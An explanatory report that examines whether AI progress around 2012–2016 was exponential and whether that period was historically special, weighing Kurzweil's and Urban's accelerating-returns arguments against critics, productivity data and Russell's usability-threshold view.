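# Was AI progress exponential in the mid-2010s, and did that make the time special?

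## The claim, and the state of AI in 2015

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that people do with their intelligence, such as recognising a face or understanding speech. Between about 2012 and 2016, the field's results improved fast enough to attract large sums of money and many newcomers, and some entrepreneurs, scientists and journalists began to call its progress exponential. Strictly, a quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, so that it doubles at regular intervals. Many who used the word also thought they were living at an exceptional moment in history. Others answered that progress came in irregular bursts, that it would level off, or that AI had seen such booms before.

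### Two claims, often made together

Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, made both claims in November 2014 in a comment on Edge, a website where scientists publish short essays. He wrote that AI, by which he did not mean narrow AI that does a single task, was growing "at a pace close to exponential". He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared from the site. According to IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, his spokespeople confirmed that he had written it, but as a private email to Edge's founder. Dataconomy's *Tesla Motors and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk Expresses Concern About Rapidly Advancing* (2014) noted that his date was much earlier than the usual one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the technological singularity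 around 2045, a supposed point after which machine-driven change becomes too fast for humans to foresee or control.

Musk's remarks about pace and danger make two separate claims, that AI progress was exponential and that the time was special, and people at the time held either view without the other. In January 2015 AI researchers began to sign an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They agreed that AI research was "progressing steadily", which does not imply exponential growth, but still called work on making AI safe and useful "both important and timely". Mallah (2015) came close to holding the first view without the second. He wrote in *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015* that people in the field acknowledged that progress was accelerating year by year, but that the pace was manageable and each system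 was still narrow.

People described the pace of AI progress loosely. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), published on the organisers' site, presented the letter as a response to "rapid progress". Musk had told his readers that without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, a London AI company in which he had invested, they could have no idea how fast AI was moving. DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), also used the milder phrase "rapid progress" in *General Purpose Learning Machines*. Steady, rapid, accelerating and exponential progress are different things. A quantity that runs 1, 4, 9, 16 is accelerating because each step is larger than the last, but it is not exponential because its percentage growth falls from 300% to 125% to 78%.

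Musk also didn't say in his comment how he measured progress. Within days, a reader on the discussion site LessWrong asked in the thread *Musk on AGI timeframes* how he or anyone else measured it. The reader considered counting published papers or patents, but thought neither was a useful proxy for knowledge. Computing power, money, test scores and usefulness to the public are all possible measures, but they don't necessarily follow the same curve.

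### Three meanings of "special"

Calling the time special was no more precise. Some people meant that change was faster than ever before. Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, published *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* in January 2016. The Forum's press release, *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), listed intelligent robots, self-driving cars and genetic editing as evidence of change "happening at exponential speed". AI accounts for only part of that list. Testing whether change was faster than ever requires a measure of its speed that exists for both 2016 and earlier periods.

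Musk warned that a decisive event was near. Such a forecast needs an event and a date. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy indicated roughly how large the event might be. It saw a serious possibility that AI would bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, or more significant than either.

Others meant that actions taken then would be unusually important for everything that followed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called such a period the "hinge of history". The open letter is closer to this meaning, since its signatories wanted safety research to start at once. But "timely" is a weaker claim, because a year can be a good time to begin research without being more important than other years.

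Any of these can be true without the others. Change may be faster than ever with no single great event ahead. A decisive event may be close but beyond anyone's influence. A few people's choices may matter a great deal while change is slow and hardly anybody is paying attention, which is a common argument for starting early. Sound evidence of exponential growth in AI therefore bears most directly on the claim about speed. Using it to support the claim about a decisive event requires a further premise about where that growth leads, and using it to support the claim about unusual influence requires one about who can affect AI's course.

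### Evidence from the time and evidence from later

Whether Musk was right and whether he had good reasons are separate questions. His reasons can be judged only by what people could have known around 2015, which here means the papers, test results, hardware trends and expert opinions that existed by about the end of 2016. Whether he was right can also be judged by later evidence, including measurements researchers made years afterwards of what was happening in 2015, and events up to November 2024, when the ten years in his forecast ended. This report keeps the two kinds of evidence apart and gives the date of any evidence from after 2016.

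Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, found that researchers posted more than 32 times as many machine-learning papers to the main preprint site in 2018 as in 2009. That is about five doublings in nine years, or an average doubling time of about 1.8 years. The growth was real, but nobody in 2015 could have seen its last three years, and the count measures how much researchers wrote rather than how capable their systems were.

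### Neural networks, graphics processors and Moore's law

Most of the excitement was about one method, the neural network. This is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In the most common form of training, the program receives an example with a human-made label, such as a photograph labelled "sunset". It produces its own answer, then changes all the weights slightly so that the answer would have been closer to the label. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates these changes, starting at the output and working back through the network. After many examples, the network can often label pictures it wasn't trained on. Researchers test it on such pictures because it could label the training pictures from memory.

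Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, one of its pioneers, used a picture of a bird to explain the layers in *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016). Units in the lowest layer respond to small edges, dark on one side and bright on the other. Units in the next layer respond to corners where edges meet, such as the tip of a beak, and units in a higher layer respond to edges in a rough circle, such as a head. A unit at the top responds to birds. Programmers don't write these rules, and probably couldn't. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, argued in *Springtime for AI* (Scientific American, June 2016) that most of what people know about the world does not exist as explicit instructions, which is why earlier attempts to program it in by hand had little success.

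The ideas were decades old. Frank Rosenblatt presented a simple neural network to the public in 1958, and Hinton and two colleagues showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. For another 25 years, neural networks could not consistently beat rival methods because they needed far more examples and computation than anyone could supply. Dean, who later led AI work at Google, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training networks with 64 processors instead of one. He later estimated that neural networks needed about a million times the computing power of 1990 to make much progress on hard problems, and that computers began to reach that level in about 2008.

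Part of the increase came from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Moore's law is an observed trend in one industry rather than a law of nature, and it doesn't measure what programs can do. Dean credits it with the whole millionfold gain, which can be right only if he uses the term broadly. Doubling every two years from 1990 to 2008 makes nine doublings, or a factor of 512, whereas a millionfold gain takes about twenty. Faster circuits and the use of more chips together helped make up the difference.

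So did graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that companies such as Nvidia designed to draw scenes in video games. Drawing a scene and training a neural network both require many simple calculations at the same time. Parloff reported that GPUs were 20 to 50 times more efficient than ordinary processors at deep learning. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training compute can rise because chips improve or because developers buy more chips or run them for longer, and only the improvement in chips is related to Moore's law.

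The missing examples came from the internet, where Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and her students collected millions of photographs. They paid online workers to label them and completed the collection, called ImageNet, in 2009. From 2010 Li ran a yearly contest on it, which made ImageNet a benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

### From AlexNet to AlphaGo

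For two years the ImageNet contest brought only marginal gains. Then in October 2012 Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won it by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network that named the main object in a photograph. Hsu (2025) reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia cards. Veteran vision researchers were unconvinced by the result, but Yann LeCun, who had pioneered this type of network, called it a turning point. Later research supported LeCun's view. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

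DeepMind's Atari paper followed in December 2013. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play seven old video games by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The network received the last four screen images, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and gave each possible joystick action a value Q, its estimate of the points still to come. Usually the program took the action with the highest value, and now and then a random one, so that it would come across new tactics. Training moved each estimate towards a better-informed target,

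r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, the second term is the highest value among the actions a′ open on the next screen s′, and γ is a discount that makes later points count for less. The program also kept a store of its past play and practised on random samples from it, since consecutive moments of a game are too alike to learn from well.

Mnih and colleagues' system outperformed every earlier method on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. They did not give it the rules, and they used the same design and settings for all seven games. However, each game needed a new network, so skill learned on one did not carry over to another. In February 2015, *Nature* published an extended version of the work covering 49 games, in which the system reached a level comparable to a professional games tester's. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reported that performance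 fell severely without the store of past play. Some games stayed difficult for years. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a month after the first Atari paper. Google did not disclose the price. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind*, repeated a figure of $400 million from the news site Re/code. The agency report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million.

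The open letter appeared on 11 January 2015. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them all three founders of DeepMind. Musk also signed, and thousands of others eventually did too. Later that month, Urban (2015) wrote about the subject for a general audience in *The AI Revolution*. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, thought Urban's posts were probably among the most-read introductions to it in years.

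Attendance at the field's main conference, held in December, had almost doubled in a year. Krakovna's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) reported almost 4,000 attendees and 400 accepted papers, and described a "visceral sense" of how quickly machine learning was moving. That same month, Musk acted on the comment he had made on Edge a year earlier by launching OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory, with the investor Sam Altman, Sutskever and others. Its explicit goal, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), was to create superintelligence, with safeguards to keep it under control.

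At the end of December Mallah predicted that an AI would dominate the board game Go in 2016. Less than three months later, in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in Seoul. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to examine them all, so AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate which side was winning, and searched ahead mainly along the lines they rated highly. It had learned from records of games between strong human players and then from games against itself.

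Everyday products were less impressive. HIIG's *The state of AI in 2015* (2016), an overview by the doctoral researcher Robin Tech, described the pace of research as "ever accelerating" but the voice assistants on people's phones as often annoying. Six months after the match in Seoul, Parloff wrote that it was not yet time to brace for the singularity, because neural networks could recognise patterns, sometimes better than people, but could not reason.

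## The argument from accelerating returns

Musk gave no measure for his claim that AI was growing at close to an exponential pace, but Kurzweil had published both a measure and a mechanism more than a decade earlier. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology as a whole speeds up because inventions help people make further inventions. He thought most people miss this because they expect change to continue at the pace they are used to. If he was right, the AI results of 2012 to 2016 were one episode in a very long acceleration, and the time was special because the acceleration had become fast enough to transform life within a few decades.

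### Kurzweil's law, step by step

Kurzweil starts with a single method of solving a problem, which he calls a paradigm, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip to make faster computers. A paradigm's performance follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens at a ceiling.

Another method then takes over and starts a new S-curve from a higher level. Kurzweil counted five methods in computing: the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide, and computing to keep improving by some other method. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he called this history a "cascade" of S-curves, which merge into one exponential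 over a long enough period.

The cycles also get shorter, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, and Kurzweil remarked on Edge that designing a computer had become much faster. Success also attracts money and people, which raises the growth rate itself. In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) applied the same reasoning to life in general: evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create better technology.

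Kurzweil's best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The vertical axis was logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would have given a straight line. The line bent upwards because the doubling time had fallen from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and then to one year.

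The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fitted the curve he wanted. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines only made the trend clearer, and asked whether anyone imagined that a calculating device from 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. That is a good answer for computing, but a weaker one for the wider law, because there is no agreed list of paradigm shifts to draw more points from.

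Kurzweil put a number on the wider law all the same. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every decade, by which he meant that the time between paradigm shifts was halving. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. The sum works if each decade runs at twice the rate of the one before:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

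If the rate rises smoothly within each decade instead, the total is about 14,800 years, a difference that hardly matters to the argument. It is doubtful whether the rate doubles every decade, and whether it could keep doing so for ten decades. Kurzweil's examples of technological steps run from fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web, and someone with a different list would get a different rate.

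He also explained why exponential growth takes people by surprise. During the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines in two years, and the general public didn't notice. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and the change was conspicuous. Kurzweil liked to add the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square that follows. Halfway through, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field. The whole board would require rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. Kurzweil wrote that computing had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, so it was just entering the second half of the board. That made 2001 sound like a turning point, but computing has no fixed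 number of doublings and therefore no halfway point.

### Urban's version for a mass audience

Urban's essay series of January 2015 carried the argument far beyond Kurzweil's own readers. The first part had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second appeared. In June, on the Future of Life Institute's site, Guan (2015) recommended the series as a "perfect primer for the layperson". According to Y Combinator (2018), people had by then read Urban's posts on AI, Musk and the puzzle of missing alien life millions of times.

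Urban's essay, which ChatGPT Lab's *AI革命* reprints in English beside a Japanese translation, opens with a figure standing on a graph of human progress, just before the line shoots up. Urban says that standing there probably feels normal, because a person on a time graph can't see what lies to the right. This answers the objection that life in 2015 did not feel extraordinary, but it gives no reason to think that the line does shoot up. Urban uses an example about time travellers to argue that it does.

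Urban imagined bringing a man from 1750 to 2015 and showing him cars, video calls and a map with a moving blue dot. He thought the shock might kill him. To shock someone else as badly with the world of 1750, the man would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, before farming and cities, because someone from 1500 would not be surprised enough. The person from 12,000 BC would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years, to find somebody who had never seen fire or heard language. So enough progress to kill a visitor from the past had taken over 100,000 years, then about 12,000 by Urban's count, then a couple of hundred. If Kurzweil was right, Urban wrote, the next such step might take only a couple of decades. In a later talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he said the shrinking intervals suggest that "we're living in a not-very-normal time".

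Few people would deny that daily life changed more between 1750 and 2015 than between 1500 and 1750. But Urban uses the deadly shock as a joke to make a serious point. He didn't measure it, and he chose the travellers himself. He guessed the lengths of three intervals, and we can't work out the length of a fourth from them. His figure of a couple of decades comes from Kurzweil's doubling and is no more reliable than that doubling.

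The essay is better known for its criticism that people expect progress to be linear. When they imagine the next thirty years, they expect about as much change as in the last thirty. Urban thought it was cleverer to extrapolate from the current rate of progress, but "still way off". If the rate doubles every decade, as Kurzweil assumed, the next thirty years bring eight times as much progress as the last thirty, and more than three times as much as the current rate would give. The criticism is fair to people who accept that growth is exponential but still extrapolate linearly, but it doesn't apply to those who doubt that progress in general is exponential.

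Urban also had an answer for people who found recent progress disappointing. He granted that the years from 2008 to 2015 had been "less groundbreaking" than those from 1995 to 2007, which brought the internet boom and the smartphone. In his account, the world was on the flat part of an S-curve, and a new spurt might be coming. The concession is odd in an essay about AI written a little over two years after AlexNet. The S-curve explanation also makes the law hard to test, because a fast decade counts as exponential growth and a slow one as the top of an S-curve. A fair test would require saying beforehand how long a slow stretch may last.

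Some of Urban's figures sounded more extreme than they were. He reported Kurzweil's view that all the progress of the twentieth century would have taken only 20 years at the pace of the year 2000, that the world had made that much progress again by 2014, and that it would do so once more by 2021. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objected that such reasoning soon becomes absurd. It does if each interval is half as long as the one before, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … adds up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the intervals are about 14, 7, 4.7 and 3.5 years. Their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Kurzweil had written in 2001 that growth rates would stay finite even at the technological singularity, and that the break would exist only from the limited point of view of people living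 through it.

The argument had reached student journalism by October 2015, when Yale Daily News' *A Mind of Its Own* cited Kurzweil for the claim that the next ten years would bring more progress than the previous 150. If total progress doubles every decade, each decade brings as much progress as all earlier history combined, and that would have been just as true of the 1950s.

### Faster at what?

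Urban also made the comparison over a shorter period, using the film *Back to the Future*, in which a teenager travels from 1985 to 1955 and finds television new and the slang strange. Urban thought a remake sending a teenager from 2015 to 1985 could show bigger differences, since the hero would land in a world without personal computers, the internet or mobile phones. He attributed this to Kurzweil's law, arguing that the world of 1985 advanced faster than the world of 1955 because it was more advanced to begin with.

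In *Kurzweilian Whiggery*, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out that he was already typing on a Macintosh in 1985, and asked whether cars, television, household appliances, space exploration, weapons and cancer treatment had changed more between 1955 and 1985 or between 1985 and 2015. The answer is easiest for space exploration, since nothing had reached orbit in 1955 and people had walked on the Moon by 1985. Jacobs picked examples to suit his case as much as Urban did, but their two lists together make it hard to believe that everything progresses at the same rate.

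Muehlhauser made the same point in his corrections of May 2015, writing that Urban's claim that change had sped up might be true of information technology but false of most other areas, such as energy and transport. Kurzweil sometimes stated the law in this narrower form. Business Insider quoted him as saying that the "fundamental measures of information technology" follow predictable exponential paths, and he illustrated this by saying that thirty steps lead to 30 if each adds one, and to about a billion if each doubles the total. The narrow law is much easier to defend, because the evidence from the 49 machines bears on it directly. It also implies much less, since cheaper computing makes a period special only if it leads to something else.

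### From computing power to human-level AI

Urban argued that accelerating returns would lead to human-level AI. He began with Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. China's Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer, already performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, but it cost $390 million and drew 24 megawatts, while a brain runs on 20 watts. Urban therefore followed Kurzweil in measuring how much computing power $1,000 would buy. In 1985 it bought about a trillionth of the brain's capacity, in 1995 a billionth, in 2005 a millionth and in 2015 a thousandth. At that pace, an ordinary computer would match the brain's capacity in 2025.

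A thousandfold gain per decade means a doubling every year, since ten doublings make 1,024. But Urban attributed the trend to Moore's law, under which each doubling takes two years. At that rate, the last thousandfold gain would take twenty years, moving the date from 2025 to 2035. Kurzweil had reconciled the two figures in 2001 by arguing that every two years, smaller circuits hold twice as many transistors and also run twice as fast, which quadruples computing power. The forecast of 2025 therefore depended on speed continuing to rise along with the number of transistors.

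Urban didn't believe computing power alone would make a machine intelligent, and he wrote that no one really knew how to make one intelligent. He described some strategies he called "far-fetched". One was to copy the brain, either loosely, as neural networks do, or by scanning a real brain slice by slice and running the result on a computer. Another was to imitate evolution by letting programs compete at tasks and combining the code of the winners. He expected that "at some point, one of them will work". His step from hardware to human-level AI depends on that expectation, which neither Kurzweil's chart nor Moore's law supports.

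Several of Muehlhauser's corrections concern this step. Urban had written that each new narrow AI system adds another brick to the road towards human-level AI. Muehlhauser answered that many such methods, probably most, would turn out to be dead ends that do well for a while before a different method replaces them, as had happened in AI so far. If he was right, even an exponentially growing number of successes did not show how far the field had come towards human-level AI. An observer in 2015 could see that deep learning was winning contests, but not whether it would reach human level or stop short as earlier methods had.

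Muehlhauser was blunter about copying the brain. Urban had reported that scientists had just emulated the 302-neuron brain of a tiny worm, and had suggested that exponential progress might soon bring an ant and then a mouse. "No we haven't," Muehlhauser replied about the worm. He thought the ability to scan brains in detail and to understand the scans would likely lag far behind computing power, so computing power would probably not be what held such projects back. In that case, the projects would not advance as fast as computing power did. He also said that approximately no neuroscientists believed the optimistic forecast that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by 2030.

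One of Muehlhauser's corrections allowed for an earlier date. A machine might need far less computing than the brain does, since evolution is a poor designer, and abundant computing lets engineers use inefficient designs. Matching the brain's capacity is therefore not strictly necessary for human-level AI, and it is not sufficient either. He also rejected Urban's suggestion that AI would reach human level mainly by improving itself. He expected human engineers to do most of that work, and self-improvement to matter mostly afterwards, in what I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design better machines.

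### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster made his law more persuasive. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of him, recalls his forecasts that by 2029 an AI would be able to do everything any human can, and by 2045 people would have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Urban wrote that Kurzweil had a "pretty good record", and linked to an article that said 86% of his predictions were right.

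Muehlhauser pointed out that this figure came from a self-assessment Kurzweil published in 2010. Independent graders had arrived at a much lower score. Muehlhauser still guessed that the record was impressive, though less so than Kurzweil believed, and gave him credit for making so many specific forecasts over several decades. Nobody else had done the same, so there was no base rate from comparable forecasters to judge his record against.

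Even if most of Kurzweil's earlier predictions came true, that would be limited evidence for his 2029 prediction. Business Insider credited him with correctly predicting that a computer would beat a human at chess. Programmers in the 1990s already knew how to write a strong chess program, and faster machines made it stronger, so anyone who could forecast computing power could forecast fairly well when a computer would win. In 2015 nobody knew how to write a program that could do everything a person can do.

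### The claim that innovation had slowed

While Urban was telling a mass audience that progress was speeding up, several well-known writers argued that innovation in general had slowed. Muehlhauser named the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon among them, and noted that others disputed their arguments. Cowen thought rich countries had already used up their easiest gains, such as free land and the spread of schooling. Gordon thought electricity, running water and the car had changed daily life more than computers had.

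Economists usually test such claims with labour productivity, or output per hour. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026), statisticians divide an index of real output by an index of the hours everyone worked, including the self-employed. If people find better ways of doing things, the figure should rise.

For the period around 2015, the American figures support Cowen and Gordon. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), reporting the Bureau's data, puts growth in output per hour at 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, or about a fifth over the twelve years. By Urban's figures, the computing power that $1,000 could buy rose a thousandfold between 2005 and 2015. Kurzweil's doubling of progress every decade would correspond to growth of about 7% a year, but the economy as a whole showed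 no such growth.

Productivity growth has since picked up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* measures growth from the start of 2023, when the acceleration began, and finds a faster rate.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year | Doubling time at that rate | Source |
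|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years | The Tribune |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | 32 years | The Tribune |
| Early 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7% | 26 years | Batten |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 years | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

All four rates describe exponential growth in the strict sense, but a quantity that takes decades to double can't transform daily life within a decade or two.

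The latest productivity figures will be revised. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 may rise too, because three weeks after the productivity release the government raised its estimate of economic growth in that quarter from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3% (Khaleej Times, *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October*, 2026).

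It is unclear how much of the pickup is due to AI. Hiring Lab's *Q2 Productivity and Costs Release* (2026) lists early effects of AI adoption as one possible cause, alongside other efficiency gains and better allocation of existing workers. Even if AI caused it, faster growth in the 2020s can't show that progress was already fast in 2015. At most it fits the idea that a new technology takes years to affect output, which would make the mid-2010s a time of preparation.

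Output per hour is also an imperfect measure of the change Urban had in mind. A free map on a phone adds little to measured output, though it would astonish the man from 1750. Muehlhauser thought that most of Urban's essay did not depend on the dispute about innovation. He was right about the part on AI, because a machine as capable as a person would be a decisive event even if cars and kitchens had hardly changed in fifty years. But the comparison between time travellers does depend on that dispute, because their shock comes from daily life as a whole, including cars and kitchens.

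## The argument that AI had crossed a practical threshold

People who doubted Kurzweil's law could still think the mid-2010s were special. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, had drafted the open letter of January 2015 and signed it first. In the slides for his lecture *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he listed as misconceptions that "IQ follows Moore's Law" and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "right around the corner". His own arguments did not require exponential progress. He thought the field had changed because several kinds of AI had become good enough to be worth paying for, and that people should prepare for much more powerful AI long before it arrived.

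### Russell's investment cycle

If a dictation program improves from getting one word in three wrong to one in four, people still won't use it, so the improvement earns nothing. Once people prefer the program to typing, each further gain brings in more users. Russell called this point the "usability threshold" and applied the idea to speech, text, object recognition, self-driving vehicles, household robots and digital assistants. According to Chace, who reported on a lecture Russell gave in Cambridge in May 2015, most people had not noticed earlier improvements because AI was still too poor to affect everyday life.

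In the Future of Life Institute's research priorities, Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark described a "virtuous cycle" that begins once AI crosses the threshold. Even small improvements are then worth large sums, so companies invest more in research, which leads to further improvements.

A good example is Google Translate, which had more than 500 million monthly users but had improved only slowly for four years when Google switched much of its traffic to neural networks in November 2016. In *The Great A.I. Awakening*, Lewis-Kraus (2016) reported that the service improved overnight by about as much as it had in all the years since its launch in 2006. More than a hundred Google researchers and engineers eventually worked on the project. The gain was valuable to Google even though it was a single jump and not part of a smooth curve.

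Russell also thought that industry had probably invested more in AI over the previous five years than governments had in the field's whole history, according to *What Do We Know about AI Timelines* (Muehlhauser 2015). Muehlhauser had warned in 2013 that a "tipping point in development incentives" could upset forecasts of AI. He later thought one could argue that this was already happening when he gave that warning.

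Muehlhauser gave no dollar figures with the estimate, and the comparison depends heavily on what counts as investment in AI. The budget for a self-driving car project, for instance, covers sensors and test drivers as well as research. If Russell was right, most of AI's money now came from a different source, but we still wouldn't know how fast the total was growing.

More investment doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, either. Suppose spending doubles every two years, but each improvement costs twice as much as the one before. Progress then continues at a steady rate of one improvement every two years. It speeds up only if the cost of each improvement rises more slowly than spending.

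The cycle wasn't specific to 2015 either. Russell's slides for a 2013 conference, *The Future of AI*, already listed accelerating progress and an "industrial and military AI race". In May 2014 he, Tegmark and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek described an "IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments" in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in The Independent. Different applications crossed the threshold at different times, so the argument fits a period of several years better than a single turning point.

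Later spending makes the mid-2010s look like an early stage. *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* reports that in February 2026 Russell described investment growing a thousandfold over a decade, from billions of dollars to trillions. He also argued that investment was outpacing what the systems could do.

### Signs of adoption

In December 2015 Jeff Dean, a senior fellow at Google, said the pace of advance in AI was "actually speeding up". Clark (2015) reported the remark in *Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence* but gave no measurement to support it. Clark credited cheaper computing, more data and free software, which had made neural networks affordable. Dean compared the change to the evolution of eyes, because computers that had seen poorly were now starting to see. His comparison describes a new ability rather than a rate of progress, which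 makes it similar to Russell's idea of a threshold.

Clark also reported that Google had gone from using deep learning sporadically in 2012 to using it in thousands of projects in 2015. Dean charted this growth in slides from about that time, *Large-Scale Deep Learning for Intelligent Computer Systems*, by counting the folders that contained files describing a model. This count gives equal weight to a major product and an abandoned trial. It also rises when an existing method spreads to another team, even if the method has not improved.

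Some of these uses clearly mattered. In 2015 Google launched RankBrain, a neural network that helps order search results, and Dean ranked it third in importance among the hundreds of signals Google's search used. He also reported that neural networks had cut word errors in speech recognition by more than 30%. These examples are better evidence of the technology's value than the number of folders is.

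The chip maker Nvidia reported even steeper growth. In figures published in January 2016, its chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, said that Nvidia had been talking to about 100 companies interested in deep learning two years earlier and was now working with more than 3,500 (Murray, 2016, *AI Goes Mainstream*). That is a doubling about every five months. But Nvidia was selling the chips, and it counted only companies that had dealt with it. The two figures also measure different things, since talking to a company is not the same as working with one. Adoption often grows by huge percentages when it starts from almost nothing, and this pace could not last, since it would have given Nvidia more than 4 million such companies by 2020.

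Companies were also competing for researchers. Lewis-Kraus reported that hiring by Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Baidu had thinned out leading university departments over four years. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally oversaw efforts to recruit graduate students, and some starting salaries reached seven figures. High salaries are better evidence than a seller's count of its contacts, because employers were risking their own money on what they expected the researchers to achieve.

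But pay also depends on how many people have the skill. According to Lewis-Kraus, only a few dozen academics worked on neural networks in about 2011. Six rich companies bidding for a small group of specialists would drive up salaries even if progress were steady. Hiring a researcher away from a university doesn't add anyone to the field, though it may give that person more data and computing power.

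AI research was moving quickly. Mallah observed that most new work in AI built on results from other teams earlier in the same year, whereas references in most other fields span decades. In April 2016, Clark predicted in *Why AI development is going to get even faster* that progress would accelerate further as researchers in other subjects took up neural networks. Google, for example, had taught robotic arms to pick up objects of any size and shape, building on work from a Berkeley laboratory the year before. Pieter Abbeel, who ran that laboratory, said that everybody who tried the methods seemed to get better results than they expected.

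Clark also said that researchers had no good method of unsupervised learning, by which he meant getting computers to learn about the world without explicit rewards or signals. So neural networks could spread into genetics and robotics even though a central problem in AI remained unsolved.

Russell also pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that DeepMind's Atari program did badly at games that require long plans. A person sees that the next task is to unlock a door and looks for the key, but the program had no concept of unlocking a door and considered only single joystick moves. A company can make a lot of money from speech recognition without solving the problem of planning ahead. Muehlhauser noted that people had also been excited in the early 1980s about commercially useful "expert systems", programs built for narrow purposes. That earlier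 commercial interest had not led to human-level AI.

### The argument from preparation

Russell's case for preparing early doesn't depend on sales or hiring. In his lecture slides, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. He and his co-authors had used a similar comparison in The Independent, where humanity promises to leave the lights on. Few people would think a delay of decades justified ignoring such a message.

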